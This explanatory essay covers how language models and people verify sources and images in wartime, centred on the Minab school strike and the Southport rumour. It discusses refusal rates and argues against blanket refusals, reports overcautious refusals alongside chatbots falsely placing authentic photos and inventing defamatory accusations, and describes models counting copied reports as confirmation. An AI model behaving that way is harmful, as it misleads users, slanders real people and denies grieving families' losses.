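Repetition overturned the ranking. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the social media version. This shifted the measure of preference by 30 points on average, though it added no new source. When two different users vouched for a single copy of the table, the average shift was only 6 points. The models evidently responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original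 ranking.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found the same weakness in six other model versions. Four copies of one record moved the models' choices by 9 to 52 points.

Metales and colleagues varied the wording and the labels as well. They gave four models false claims attributed to invented outlets. The claims were about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

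| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim from a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks best, but its 0% acceptance rate for copies with the note is not quite a success, because three copies should count for as much as one report and it accepted 64% of single reports. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. An assistant that behaved this way would reject accurate agency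 reports because many newspapers had printed them.

Every model in that experiment is now old or small, and newer models vary widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting sources, one that had been right in seven of its last eight reports and another that had been right in four of eight. They swapped the two records and measured how often each model's choice changed with them. Most of the stronger models could identify the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. But the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero.

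The models ranked in a different order on how much the independence of sources affected them. Whether the reports came from separate original records or a shared one made a difference of 70 points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1 for GPT-6 Sol. In another comparison, where two messengers passed on either the same record or separate ones, the difference for GPT-6 Sol was 42 points. In Admiralty terms, GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the letter, which rates the source's reliability, and GPT-5.4 relied heavily on independence, which is one factor in the number that rates the information's credibility. A user cannot tell which kind of judgement went into an answer.

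Developers can change this to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues put the facts about each source in a structured record and added a rule for weighing them, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 64 points in one Qwen model. A smaller Qwen model barely responded. The scenarios in all these experiments are artificial, and the researchers usually told the models explicitly who copied whom.

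### What an assistant can find out about its sources

A reporter who isn't sure whether two accounts are independent can call both people and ask. An assistant that only searches the web can't call a witness, hear her hesitate or ask who else was in the room. It also knows a source's record only from what others have published about it, whereas a correspondent may have dealt with the same press officer for years and remember which of his statements were false.

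An AI assistant can read reports in many languages and compare far more articles than an editor has time for. This should make it good at tracing a story to its origin, which a two-source check often requires. It could look for the earliest version, follow each article's attributions back, and check whether later versions contain anything new.

Metales and colleagues tested a simple version of the last step. Independent reporting usually adds another witness, figure or quotation, so they measured the share of names, numbers and quotations in a later article that were missing from the earlier one. If the share was below 40%, they treated the later article as a copy. The test caught 91% of articles that the phi4 model had paraphrased, whereas comparing the text directly caught none. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

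The same test caught 17% of cases in which two outlets' articles came from the same source in the ordinary way. A journalist who rewrites a press release generally adds names and background, which the software counts as new evidence. Three articles about the clinic could each add a paragraph on the town's history and still have the ministry as their only source for the strike. An assistant therefore has to check where the particular claim came from, since the rest of the article may well be original.

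Training can improve how answers use their sources. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a reward for well-supported answers and had a separate model judge the results. The share of answers citing at least two independent origins rose from 31% to 62%, with no change to the pages the model received. Some of that gain may come from answers that only look better supported to an automated judge.

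Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, point out that AI agents that share a model family, document collection or upstream tool may supply much less independent information than the same number of unrelated agents. Two assistants that found the same article don't confirm each other, just as two newspapers that bought the same agency story don't.

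A fixed two-source threshold also performs badly as a filter. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims had only one source, and each copied lie had one origin and ten copies. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two apparently separate origins accepted half of the true claims but still accepted 57% of the copied lies, because with ten copies there was a good chance that the software would fail to recognize at least one as a copy. This second rule also accepted every lie that two outlets coordinated without copying each other.

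Removing the detected copies and letting a model judge what was left worked better. Across four models, the share of copied lies that were accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of truths accepted fell by at most about 4 points. The researchers chose the proportion of single-source truths themselves, but in the first hours after an attack it could easily be higher than half.

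For an AI assistant, the newsroom rule on second sources limits when it can call a claim "confirmed" more than when it can answer. It should say a second source confirms a claim only if it can name two original sources and explain how each knows. If it can't tell whether two reports are independent, it can still mention both, but it should say that it can't tell and not present the second as confirmation.

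In the clinic case, an interview with a nurse who was in the building would count as the second source unless the ministry had arranged it.

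## How investigators check images, places and times

Open-source investigation establishes facts from publicly available material such as videos, satellite images and records, and it relies heavily on comparing one piece of material with another. When a nurse says that a missile hit her clinic, a reporter has to decide whether to believe her. If she also filmed the damage, anyone can compare the buildings in her video with a satellite image, and the comparison works whether or not she is honest.

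Investigators used most of these verification methods on the strike that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. A UN mission has since called the strike a US war crime, though the Trump administration had not acknowledged responsibility by October, according to Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026). AI assistants later made serious errors about a genuine photograph of the graves, so we can compare how investigators and AI assistants handled pictures of the same event.

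### The Berkeley Protocol

The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a guide mainly for people whose evidence may end up in court. Under the Protocol, investigators examine the source (who posted the material, what else they posted and whose side they are on), the file and the content, and then check that the three are consistent. The file may include metadata, which are details such as time and place that a camera can store with a picture. Social media platforms often remove metadata, so investigators of war footage may have little to go on except the content and the account that posted it.

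Investigators who follow the Protocol also start by listing what they know, what they are assuming and what they don't know. An AI assistant could do the same before it writes an answer, which would make it less likely to present an assumption as a fact.

Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter, argues in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) that much of the Protocol doesn't suit journalists, who can't formally document every transfer of a file before a 6 p.m. deadline. She would keep the methods but treat their results as leads rather than conclusions. In her example, Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, located an execution site in 2017 from videos and satellite pictures. The satellite pictures showed what looked like bloodstains exactly where the victims had died. She thinks it would still take a witness or an analysis of the stains to confirm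 that they were blood.

### Locating the school

An investigative journalist describes the first days of work on Minab in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). The journalist took still frames from several points in a video of a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building, then looked for matching pictures elsewhere on the web using reverse image search on Google, Bing and Yandex. The video had first appeared on 28 February.

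A copy from 2023 would have proved the caption false. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence, because search engines miss a lot of video. OHCHR recommends calling the earliest result the "first copy found online", since someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared one privately.

The next step was geolocation, which means finding where an image was taken by matching its features to maps and satellite pictures. A source had told the journalist that the school was on Resalat Boulevard, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The journalist spent about half an hour searching along the boulevard in Google Earth for a building whose outline and large trees matched the image. Then someone on Telegram posted a match that also used the pattern of the kerb, and the journalist confirmed the exact spot.

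Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, reached the same coordinates. New Lines Magazine counts the three results as independent, which is slightly generous because the journalist had seen the Telegram post before finishing. This matters much less than it would with witnesses, because anyone who doubts a geolocation can open the satellite picture and compare the trees. Witnesses who have talked to each other may share a mistake that nobody can detect afterwards.

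By 2 March, investigators knew that the video showed the school and that it stood beside a military base, but they did not know who had hit the school. The journalist wrote that this would remain unknown without weapon fragments or footage of the impact.

Supporters of Iran's former monarchy were already blaming a misfired IRGC rocket, and posted a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which you can't see from Minab, and another investigator traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away. A screenshot of an IRGC "confession" came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. These checks discredited the evidence for the misfire story but didn't prove the story false, since people can illustrate a true claim with a fake picture. The article's headline therefore goes slightly beyond what the journalist had established by then.

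### Identifying the missile

On 8 March the Iranian state news agency Mehr released a seven-second clip of a missile hitting a building, with a caption saying it showed the strike on the school. Bellingcat geolocated it first. NPR, the US public radio network, then checked the location itself and traced the camera to a building site across the street from the school compound, as it explains in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). The matching details included a sign at the entrance to the compound's clinic. AP did a separate geolocation using a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles, according to its reporter Julia Frankel.

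The location showed that the caption was wrong. The missile in the clip hits a building inside the compound, probably the clinic, while smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) states that this particular missile did not hit the school. A verdict of "real" or "fake" can't express that the footage was genuine but its caption was false.

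To identify a weapon, investigators compare its shape with pictures of known types. Bellingcat's Trevor Ball identified this one as a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile. Amnesty International called it "very likely" a Tomahawk, based on its wings and large squared fins. Because the picture quality was poor, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms expert whom NPR consulted, said only that it appeared consistent with a Tomahawk. He also said it didn't look like any known Iranian cruise missile. The US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, so identifying the missile as one also suggests that the US fired it.

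That is strong evidence that the US struck the compound. Concluding that a Tomahawk also hit the school takes a further inference, which is reasonable because the nearest building struck in the compound was about 74 metres away. Iranian state television showed missile parts that it said came from the school. Bellingcat identified them as Tomahawk parts, and the New York Times matched a contract number on one of them, but Bellingcat could not verify where they were found.

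Another reason NPR gave for thinking the clip authentic was that AI-generated war videos usually lack details of a specific, little-known place and often get the physics wrong. Physics errors will probably become a less reliable clue as video generators improve. The match with an obscure clinic's sign should stay reliable for longer, although a forger with photographs of the street could presumably reproduce the sign too.

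Satellite pictures let investigators check the strike without relying on anyone in Iran. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found that the strike had also hit the clinic and other nearby buildings, and three independent experts confirmed that reading of the images. Amnesty International used older pictures to show that new walls and three new gates had separated the school from the base by 2016. Such pictures can show that the building looked like a school from above, but not what the people who chose the target knew.

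### Telling the time from shadows

In late March, Iran's foreign ministry released two longer-range videos, and Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used shadows to work out when they were filmed. Investigators call this chronolocation.

A pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan(*a*), where *a* is the angle of the sun above the horizon. In Minab on 28 February, the sun is highest at about 11:54 local time. At 14:00 it is about 44 degrees up, and a ten-metre pole casts a shadow roughly 10.5 metres long. The shadow is the same length at about 9:48, but investigators can tell the two times apart by its direction, which is north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. Once they have geolocated a video, they know which way its walls and streets run and can use them to work out the direction of a shadow.

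Bellingcat's investigators did this with SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place and time. They applied the method to the new videos, to Mehr's clip and to a Telegram video of the damaged school.

| Footage | What it shows | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new video | At least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, the fourth of them in the area of the school | 10:30 to 11:30 | Whether the fourth hit the school or a building 100 metres away |
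| Telegram video | The school smouldering | About the same as the first new video | What hit the school |
| Mehr's clip | One missile hitting the compound | 13:30 to 14:30 | Whether the same type of missile hit the school |
| Second new video | Three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two other buildings, including the impact in Mehr's clip | Same attack as Mehr's clip | Anything in the north of the compound, beside the school |

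So the strikes came in at least two waves, at least an hour apart, and the school was burning before the wave in which investigators could identify Tomahawks. This corrected NPR's earlier impression, a reasonable one given the smoke in Mehr's clip, that the missile struck shortly after the school was hit.

Shadows are much less useful for establishing the date than the time. The sun follows almost the same path the day before, and a similar one in mid-October and on the same date in other years. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as the earliest upload, weather records or a satellite picture. Amnesty International had a picture from 10:23 that morning in which the school was still undamaged. Together, the picture and the shadows place the strike on the school between 10:23 and roughly 11:30, and neither depends on the Iranian officials who gave the time as 10:45.

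Bellingcat also reported that the second video contained two small glitches and added annotations. It asked the ministry whether a longer version of the first video existed, but got no reply. A longer version might show which building the fourth missile hit.

### Keeping a copy

Platforms are particularly likely to remove graphic footage, which may also be the most important evidence. OHCHR therefore recommends saving the best available copy before continuing to verify it. For use in court, investigators should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. They should also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, and then work on a duplicate, leaving the original untouched.

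A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since an investigator saved it, but not that the video was authentic when it arrived. An AI assistant needs only a small part of this routine. A link to a Telegram post is of little use to a reader if the post disappears the next day, so the answer could at least state when the assistant opened the post and what the post showed.

### The photograph of the graves

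Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed it was authentic.

The Guardian reported in March 2026 that Google's Gemini had placed a photograph of the Minab graves in Turkey, then Gaza, then Tehran, while xAI's Grok had placed it in Jakarta. The AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* records that both assistants reportedly mistook the authentic photograph for images of unrelated disasters.

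Gemini placed the cemetery in three different locations, so at least two of its answers were wrong. The changes suggest that none of the answers came from matching trees, walls or paths. The model probably recognised a type of picture, rows of new graves, and named a place where such pictures have come from. A language model can do this without running an image search.

In 2025, Grok misidentified a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza. DW found that Grok had placed it in Iraq in 2014. For *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, AAP FactCheck searched for the supposed original among Reuters pictures of refugees from Iraq's Yazidi minority. None matched, though one showed a girl who vaguely resembled the one in Gaza. An expert told AAP that Grok can produce something that looks like a fact-check but may not actually be carrying one out. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*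 (2025) describes another case, in which Grok said a photograph taken in Gaza by an AFP journalist was from Yemen years earlier.

In the tests behind Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, models did best on location, worse on date and worst on the photographer's name. When a model got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too. Human investigators can also start with a wrong guess, but they are supposed to abandon it when details in the photo, such as the trees, don't fit.

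### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a more systematic test in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again after publication.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors over five months, 33 before publication and six after. Some entries cover a single wrong answer, while others cover the same mistake made by four models. These figures can't be turned into an error rate because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. The questions also aren't a random sample, since fact-checkers pick claims that have already fooled people.

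In many of the errors, the AI system took a fake for the real thing. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. In other errors, the system placed real footage in the wrong location. Grok said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and said the video matched footage of a residential building on Corkidi Street that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024. The date, outlet and street make that answer look more like real verification than most correct answers do.

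In the one clear case of the opposite error, Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its article.

Several models corrected their answers after publication, often by citing Full Fact. This helps later readers, but fact-checks are usually unavailable during the first hours of an attack.

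Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a later retest. The first point is fair, but the retest is less persuasive because Full Fact had presumably published its articles by then. OpenAI said that the test did not represent the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. If a model couldn't open the picture, the test is weak evidence of how well it reads pictures, but its answer should have made that clear.

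### Where AI models help

Models can be very good at guessing where a photograph was taken. Georgia Tech, whose researchers tested models with help from a world champion of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, reports that the models are surprisingly good even without special training. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in 500 tests run in June 2025, one of OpenAI's models beat Google Lens, a standard geolocation tool, though Lens beat most of the other models. The researcher behind those tests told Columbia Journalism Review that models sometimes pick out features he might have missed.

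Such a guess, like a reporter's hunch, is a useful place to start checking. If the model's guess is Jakarta, looking for the cemetery there takes an investigator a few minutes.

An image search helps a model only if the model uses it well. *REVERSE* (2026) describes models that crop the wrong part of a picture, search for that and follow misleading results to the wrong place. Others find the right candidate but can't tell it from similar ones. The project trained a small model with rewards for choosing useful regions, separating good evidence from bad and getting the location right, and reports strong results on standard tests. This approach is closer to what the journalist did in Minab, and it seems more promising than making models better at guessing, because a reader could inspect the search results behind the answer.

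Chatbots had mixed results checking images in ordinary use in 2026. In September, an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, Grok repeatedly called it authentic, and Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). The same month, Novak's *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (2026) reported that chatbots insisted an AI-generated picture of a rescuer at the World Trade Center was real.

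Investigators can expose some fakes with a test that others can repeat. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the earliest versions of a picture of the German chancellor with Jeffrey Epstein contained an invisible watermark that pointed to Google's AI. Document numbers visible in the picture also matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein files. A watermark is good evidence, but its absence proves very little, because some generators don't add one and editing or copying may have removed it.

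### The liar's dividend

Researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for a side effect of convincing fakes. Once people know that software can fabricate a video, anyone embarrassed by a genuine video can call it fabricated. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, and that in the graves case the state's own evidence was dismissed in the same way. The families of the dead children then had to prove that their loss was real.

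People can be accused of being AI-generated on very little evidence. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online for food. People decided he was AI-generated because the blanket in his photograph had nonsense words on it, such as "pealistic". Image generators do produce garbled text, but it also appears on cheap blankets made with decorative English.

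Some people create false grounds for doubting real images. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photograph from a Gaza hospital, and others circulated the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. Two years later a commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the Iranian state's massacres in January 2026. The killings were real, and according to Alimardani and Rigot the fake helped the state cast suspicion on genuine records of them.

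It is still reasonable to be suspicious of pictures, even when they come from an agency. DW describes how AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, passed through a French agency and several others before reaching Der Spiegel and the broadcaster RTL. Each company trusted the one before it. An AI assistant that accepted pictures because of the agency's name would have made the same mistake.

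Confidently calling an image fake can do as much harm as confidently calling it real, and tools that look for signs of AI produce more false alarms than people tend to expect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 war photographs are fake, and a tool flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine photographs. It will flag 90 fakes and 90 genuine photographs, so half of the photographs it flags will be genuine. That share rises as fakes get rarer.

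Believing a fake massacre is real is a very serious error, because people may support retaliation for something that never happened. Someone who wrongly thinks a real massacre was faked has reason to stop looking into it and to distrust the next witness. Corrections often arrive after people have made up their minds. An assistant without evidence either way shouldn't call a massacre fake just because that sounds more cautious.

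### What an honest answer about an image would contain

"Is this real?" usually combines several questions. The user may want to know whether a camera took the picture, where and when it was taken, whether the caption is accurate, or who was responsible for what it shows. For Mehr's clip, investigators could establish the location with great confidence, but the caption was wrong and the clip could not show what had hit the school. An assistant should answer each question separately and not treat a good answer to one as an answer to the others.

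An AI system should report which checks it ran and the results, in enough detail for the user to repeat them. If it says that a picture comes from Jakarta, it should link to the picture of Jakarta it used for comparison and name the features that match. If it can't, it should call Jakarta a guess or leave it out. Most users won't repeat the comparison, but a journalist or a relative of someone who died might. A developer could also test automatically whether the linked picture exists.

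The checks an assistant didn't run matter as much as the ones it ran. An assistant that has only looked at a picture can describe what it sees, but it hasn't searched for older copies or compared the place with a map. If it reports seeing no signs of AI generation, it still hasn't shown that the picture is authentic.

Finally, the answer should say what evidence would settle the question. For the graves, an assistant with image search might have written: "I found no copy of this picture from before March 2026. I haven't matched the place to a map, so I can't confirm that it is Minab. A satellite picture of the cemetery from that week, or a second photograph from another angle, would help settle it." Without image search, the assistant would have to replace the first sentence with "I couldn't look for earlier copies of this picture."

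This answer is less satisfying than "Jakarta", but with it the AI would not have told grieving families that the graves belonged to someone else. It also gives the user something to look for, a satellite picture with the same rows of graves. That would establish the place and narrow down the date, though it could not show who fired the missile.

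## When to repeat an unconfirmed claim and when to hold it back

Editors had to decide on the first day what to print about who carried out the strike on the Minab school. The clip in which Bellingcat recognised a Tomahawk missile was not released until more than a week later. An editor can publish an unconfirmed claim, publish it with a warning, or wait, and has to choose before anyone works on the wording.

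An editor can also split the claim. "Police have arrested a 17-year-old" can go out at once while his rumoured name waits.

### What editors weigh

Newsroom codes differ in detail, but most decisions about repeating an unconfirmed claim depend on public interest, the harm if the claim is false, urgency, and how widely the claim already circulates. A claim is in the public interest if people need it to protect themselves, to vote or to hold someone to account, not if they are merely curious about it. Circulation is the hardest to weigh, because denying a rumour that only fifty people have seen introduces it to many more people, but once a million people have seen it, ignoring it leaves them without an answer.

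Two equally uncertain claims can come out very differently:

| | A rumoured name for an attacker | A rumoured evacuation order |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest in the first hours | Low, since most readers can do nothing with the name | High, since residents have to decide whether to leave |
| Harm if the claim is false | Threats to an innocent person, or violence against a group | Needless flight, perhaps along a dangerous road |
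| Harm if it is true and the editor waits | Readers learn the name later | People may die |
| Effect of wide circulation | A reason to publish any police denial quickly | A reason to find out quickly what the authorities have said |

Reuters tells its journalists in *Standards & Values* to report facts, not rumours, except when a rumour affects financial markets. Readers then need to know why prices are moving, and reporters must try to verify or disprove the rumour. The exception makes sense because the rumour has had a real effect. "Traders are selling on a rumour that the bank is insolvent" can be true even if the bank is sound, although publishing it may well speed up the selling.

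*Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's guidelines, puts due accuracy ahead of speed in news. Staff should be open about what they don't know, and they must refer some decisions to a senior editor in advance, including some that rest on a single unnamed source. An assistant that answers within seconds has nobody to refer a decision to, but a developer could make it search further before it repeats a serious accusation.

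Editors are stricter about naming suspects. In the UK they normally wait until police charge someone, partly for legal reasons. The Supreme Court held in Bloomberg v ZXC (2022) that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until they face charges. After an arrest, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publishing anything that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to a trial. Defendants under 18 also have anonymity in youth courts.

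American editors have fewer legal limits and rely more on their own policies. Three days after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the New York Post put a photo of two young men on its front page under the headline "Bag Men" and reported that investigators were circulating their picture. Neither man was involved in the bombing, and the Post settled after they sued.

### Repetition in defamation law

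The Post's attribution to investigators would have been little help in an English court. Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats a libel is as liable as if they had made the accusation themselves. Lord Devlin said in Lewis v Daily Telegraph (1964) that a publisher can't escape liability by adding "it is rumoured that" and then proving that the rumour existed. A newspaper that prints "The mayor is rumoured to take bribes" and wants to defend it as true has to prove that the mayor took bribes. Newsrooms, by contrast, consider an attributed sentence accurate if the source said it.

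Without exceptions, the rule would keep newspapers from reporting many important accusations they can't yet prove. In Reynolds v Times Newspapers (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, therefore recognised a defence for responsible journalism on matters of public concern. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued over a Sunday Times article that he said accused him of misleading parliament. The newspaper still lost, largely because its British edition had left out his explanation.

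Lord Nicholls listed ten things for courts to consider. An assistant that answers from the web could satisfy only some of them:

| Reynolds factor | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|
| 1. How serious the allegation is | Judge this from the allegation itself |
| 2. How far the subject is of public concern | Usually judge this too |
| 3. Whether the source has direct knowledge or an axe to grind | Learn only what others have published about the source |
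| 4. What steps the publisher took to verify the allegation | Search and compare pages, but not call witnesses |
| 5. Whether a respected investigation has already examined it | Find the investigation, if it is public |
| 6. How urgent the matter is | Ask about the user's situation, which an editor can't do |
| 7. Whether the publisher asked the accused for comment | Nothing |
| 8. Whether the report gives the gist of the accused's side | Include it, if someone has published it |
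| 9. Whether the tone raises a question or adopts the allegation as fact | Control this fully |
| 10. The circumstances and timing of publication | See one conversation, but not how many other people are asking |

Parliament replaced the Reynolds defence with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales. Publishers must now show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The Supreme Court held in Serafin v Malkiewicz (2020) that judges shouldn't use the ten Reynolds factors as a checklist, though some may still be relevant to whether the belief was reasonable.

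Section 4 also protects accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute involving the claimant. When the court decides whether the publisher of such an account had a reasonable belief, it must disregard the publisher's failure to verify the allegation. The Court of Appeal had already protected such a report in Roberts v Gable (2007), in which an anti-fascist magazine recounted accusations of theft between factions of the far-right British National Party. The magazine didn't have to verify the accusations because it hadn't adopted either side's story.

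The reasonable belief requirement is hard to apply to an AI assistant. A court can ask a newspaper editor why she ran a story, but nobody at an AI company reads a particular answer or decides to publish it before the user sees it, so it isn't clear whose belief would count.

The US doctrine of neutral reportage comes from Edwards v. National Audubon Society (1977). The New York Times had reported the Audubon Society's charge that scientists who used its bird counts to defend the insecticide DDT were being paid to lie, and had printed replies from the scientists. Three of the scientists sued and won before a jury, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict against the Times. It held that when a responsible, prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the Constitution protects accurate and disinterested reporting of those charges, whatever the reporter privately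 thinks of them. Several other US courts have rejected the doctrine, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

Even where it applies, the doctrine wouldn't cover most wartime rumours, since an anonymous account on X is neither prominent nor responsible. Libel law also offers little protection against many of the false claims that matter most in a war. The House of Lords held in Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers (1993) that government bodies can't sue for libel, so a false report that an army shelled a clinic would rarely reach an English court. A developer that worried only about lawsuits would therefore check claims about a businessman more carefully than claims about what caused a massacre.

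### Chatbots in court

The best-known cases about chatbots concern accusations that the AI apparently made up. Walters v. OpenAI began after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit and it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, gives the three grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Riehl had seen several disclaimers and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

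Google has had less success in 2026. Jimmy Keene, a former FBI informant, sued over AI Overviews, including one that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Google argued that users could have easily checked the link. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the case proceed, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He reasoned that citations make an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, so many ordinary users would see no need to check. He also distinguished Riehl, who had deliberately sought out a chatbot, from someone who runs a basic Google search.

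In the other US case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained of 22 false statements, including accusations of rape. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His best evidence is probably the timing. He says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. The judge had not seen the letters, but they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that possibility was enough for the suit to proceed at this stage.

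The low threshold also helped Starbuck with a much weaker piece of evidence. He alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a system he accused of constantly inventing things. Adams accepted the figure for now because it could be true, but no careful editor would print it on that basis. Both US rulings only allow the cases to continue, and neither judge has found Google liable.

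Munich Regional Court I (2026) went further on 28 May 2026, holding that AI Overviews are Google's own content, so Google is directly liable for false statements in them and can't rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosting services. An overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews use their own wording, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also found a disclaimer insufficient, ASIS International reports. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

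None of these four cases involved an assistant that accurately repeated somebody else's accusation. An answer such as "Posts on X accuse the mayor of taking bribes" would involve the repetition rule much more directly. The disputes may be moving in that direction. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh lists what he counts as the eighth and ninth such suits in US courts, and both allege that an AI mischaracterised real events instead of inventing them. In England, Tedone notes, a claimant might struggle to prove serious harm if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it.

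### When the user brings the rumour

An editor who holds back a rumour keeps it from readers who haven't heard it. An assistant can't do this by refusing to say whether a rumour is true, because the user who asks has already heard it, and the refusal may leave them believing it. The editor's reasons for silence apply more directly when the user asks an open question such as "Who did it?" and the assistant finds the rumour in its search results. An assistant that repeats the rumour is then publishing it, possibly to thousands of people who ask the same thing, in private answers that no editor sees.

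When NewsGuard tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news, they declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over that year, the share of answers repeating the falsehood rose by 17 percentage points, and the share debunking it rose by 14. The change was worthwhile on those questions only if a debunking does at least about 1.2 times as much good as a repeated falsehood does harm. The comparison is rough because the claims and the chatbots also changed.

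The test also makes refusal look better than it is, because every claim in it was false. Refusing a question about a false claim avoids a possible error, but refusing to say whether a bridge is closed may withhold a correct answer that somebody needs. Some chatbots in 2024 presumably refused because they couldn't search the web, and assistants should still admit when they have that limit. They should mainly give up refusals that cover a whole subject when only one detail is dangerous.

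### A name for the Southport attacker

On 29 July 2024, a teenager stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media users were falsely naming the attacker as Ali Al-Shakati and claiming he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. One widely shared post included the words "if this is true", but the caveat did little to slow the rumour. Police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked police outside the town's mosque, and riots followed in other towns. The attacker, Axel Rudakubana, was 17 and had been born in Cardiff. A judge allowed the media to name him on 1 August.

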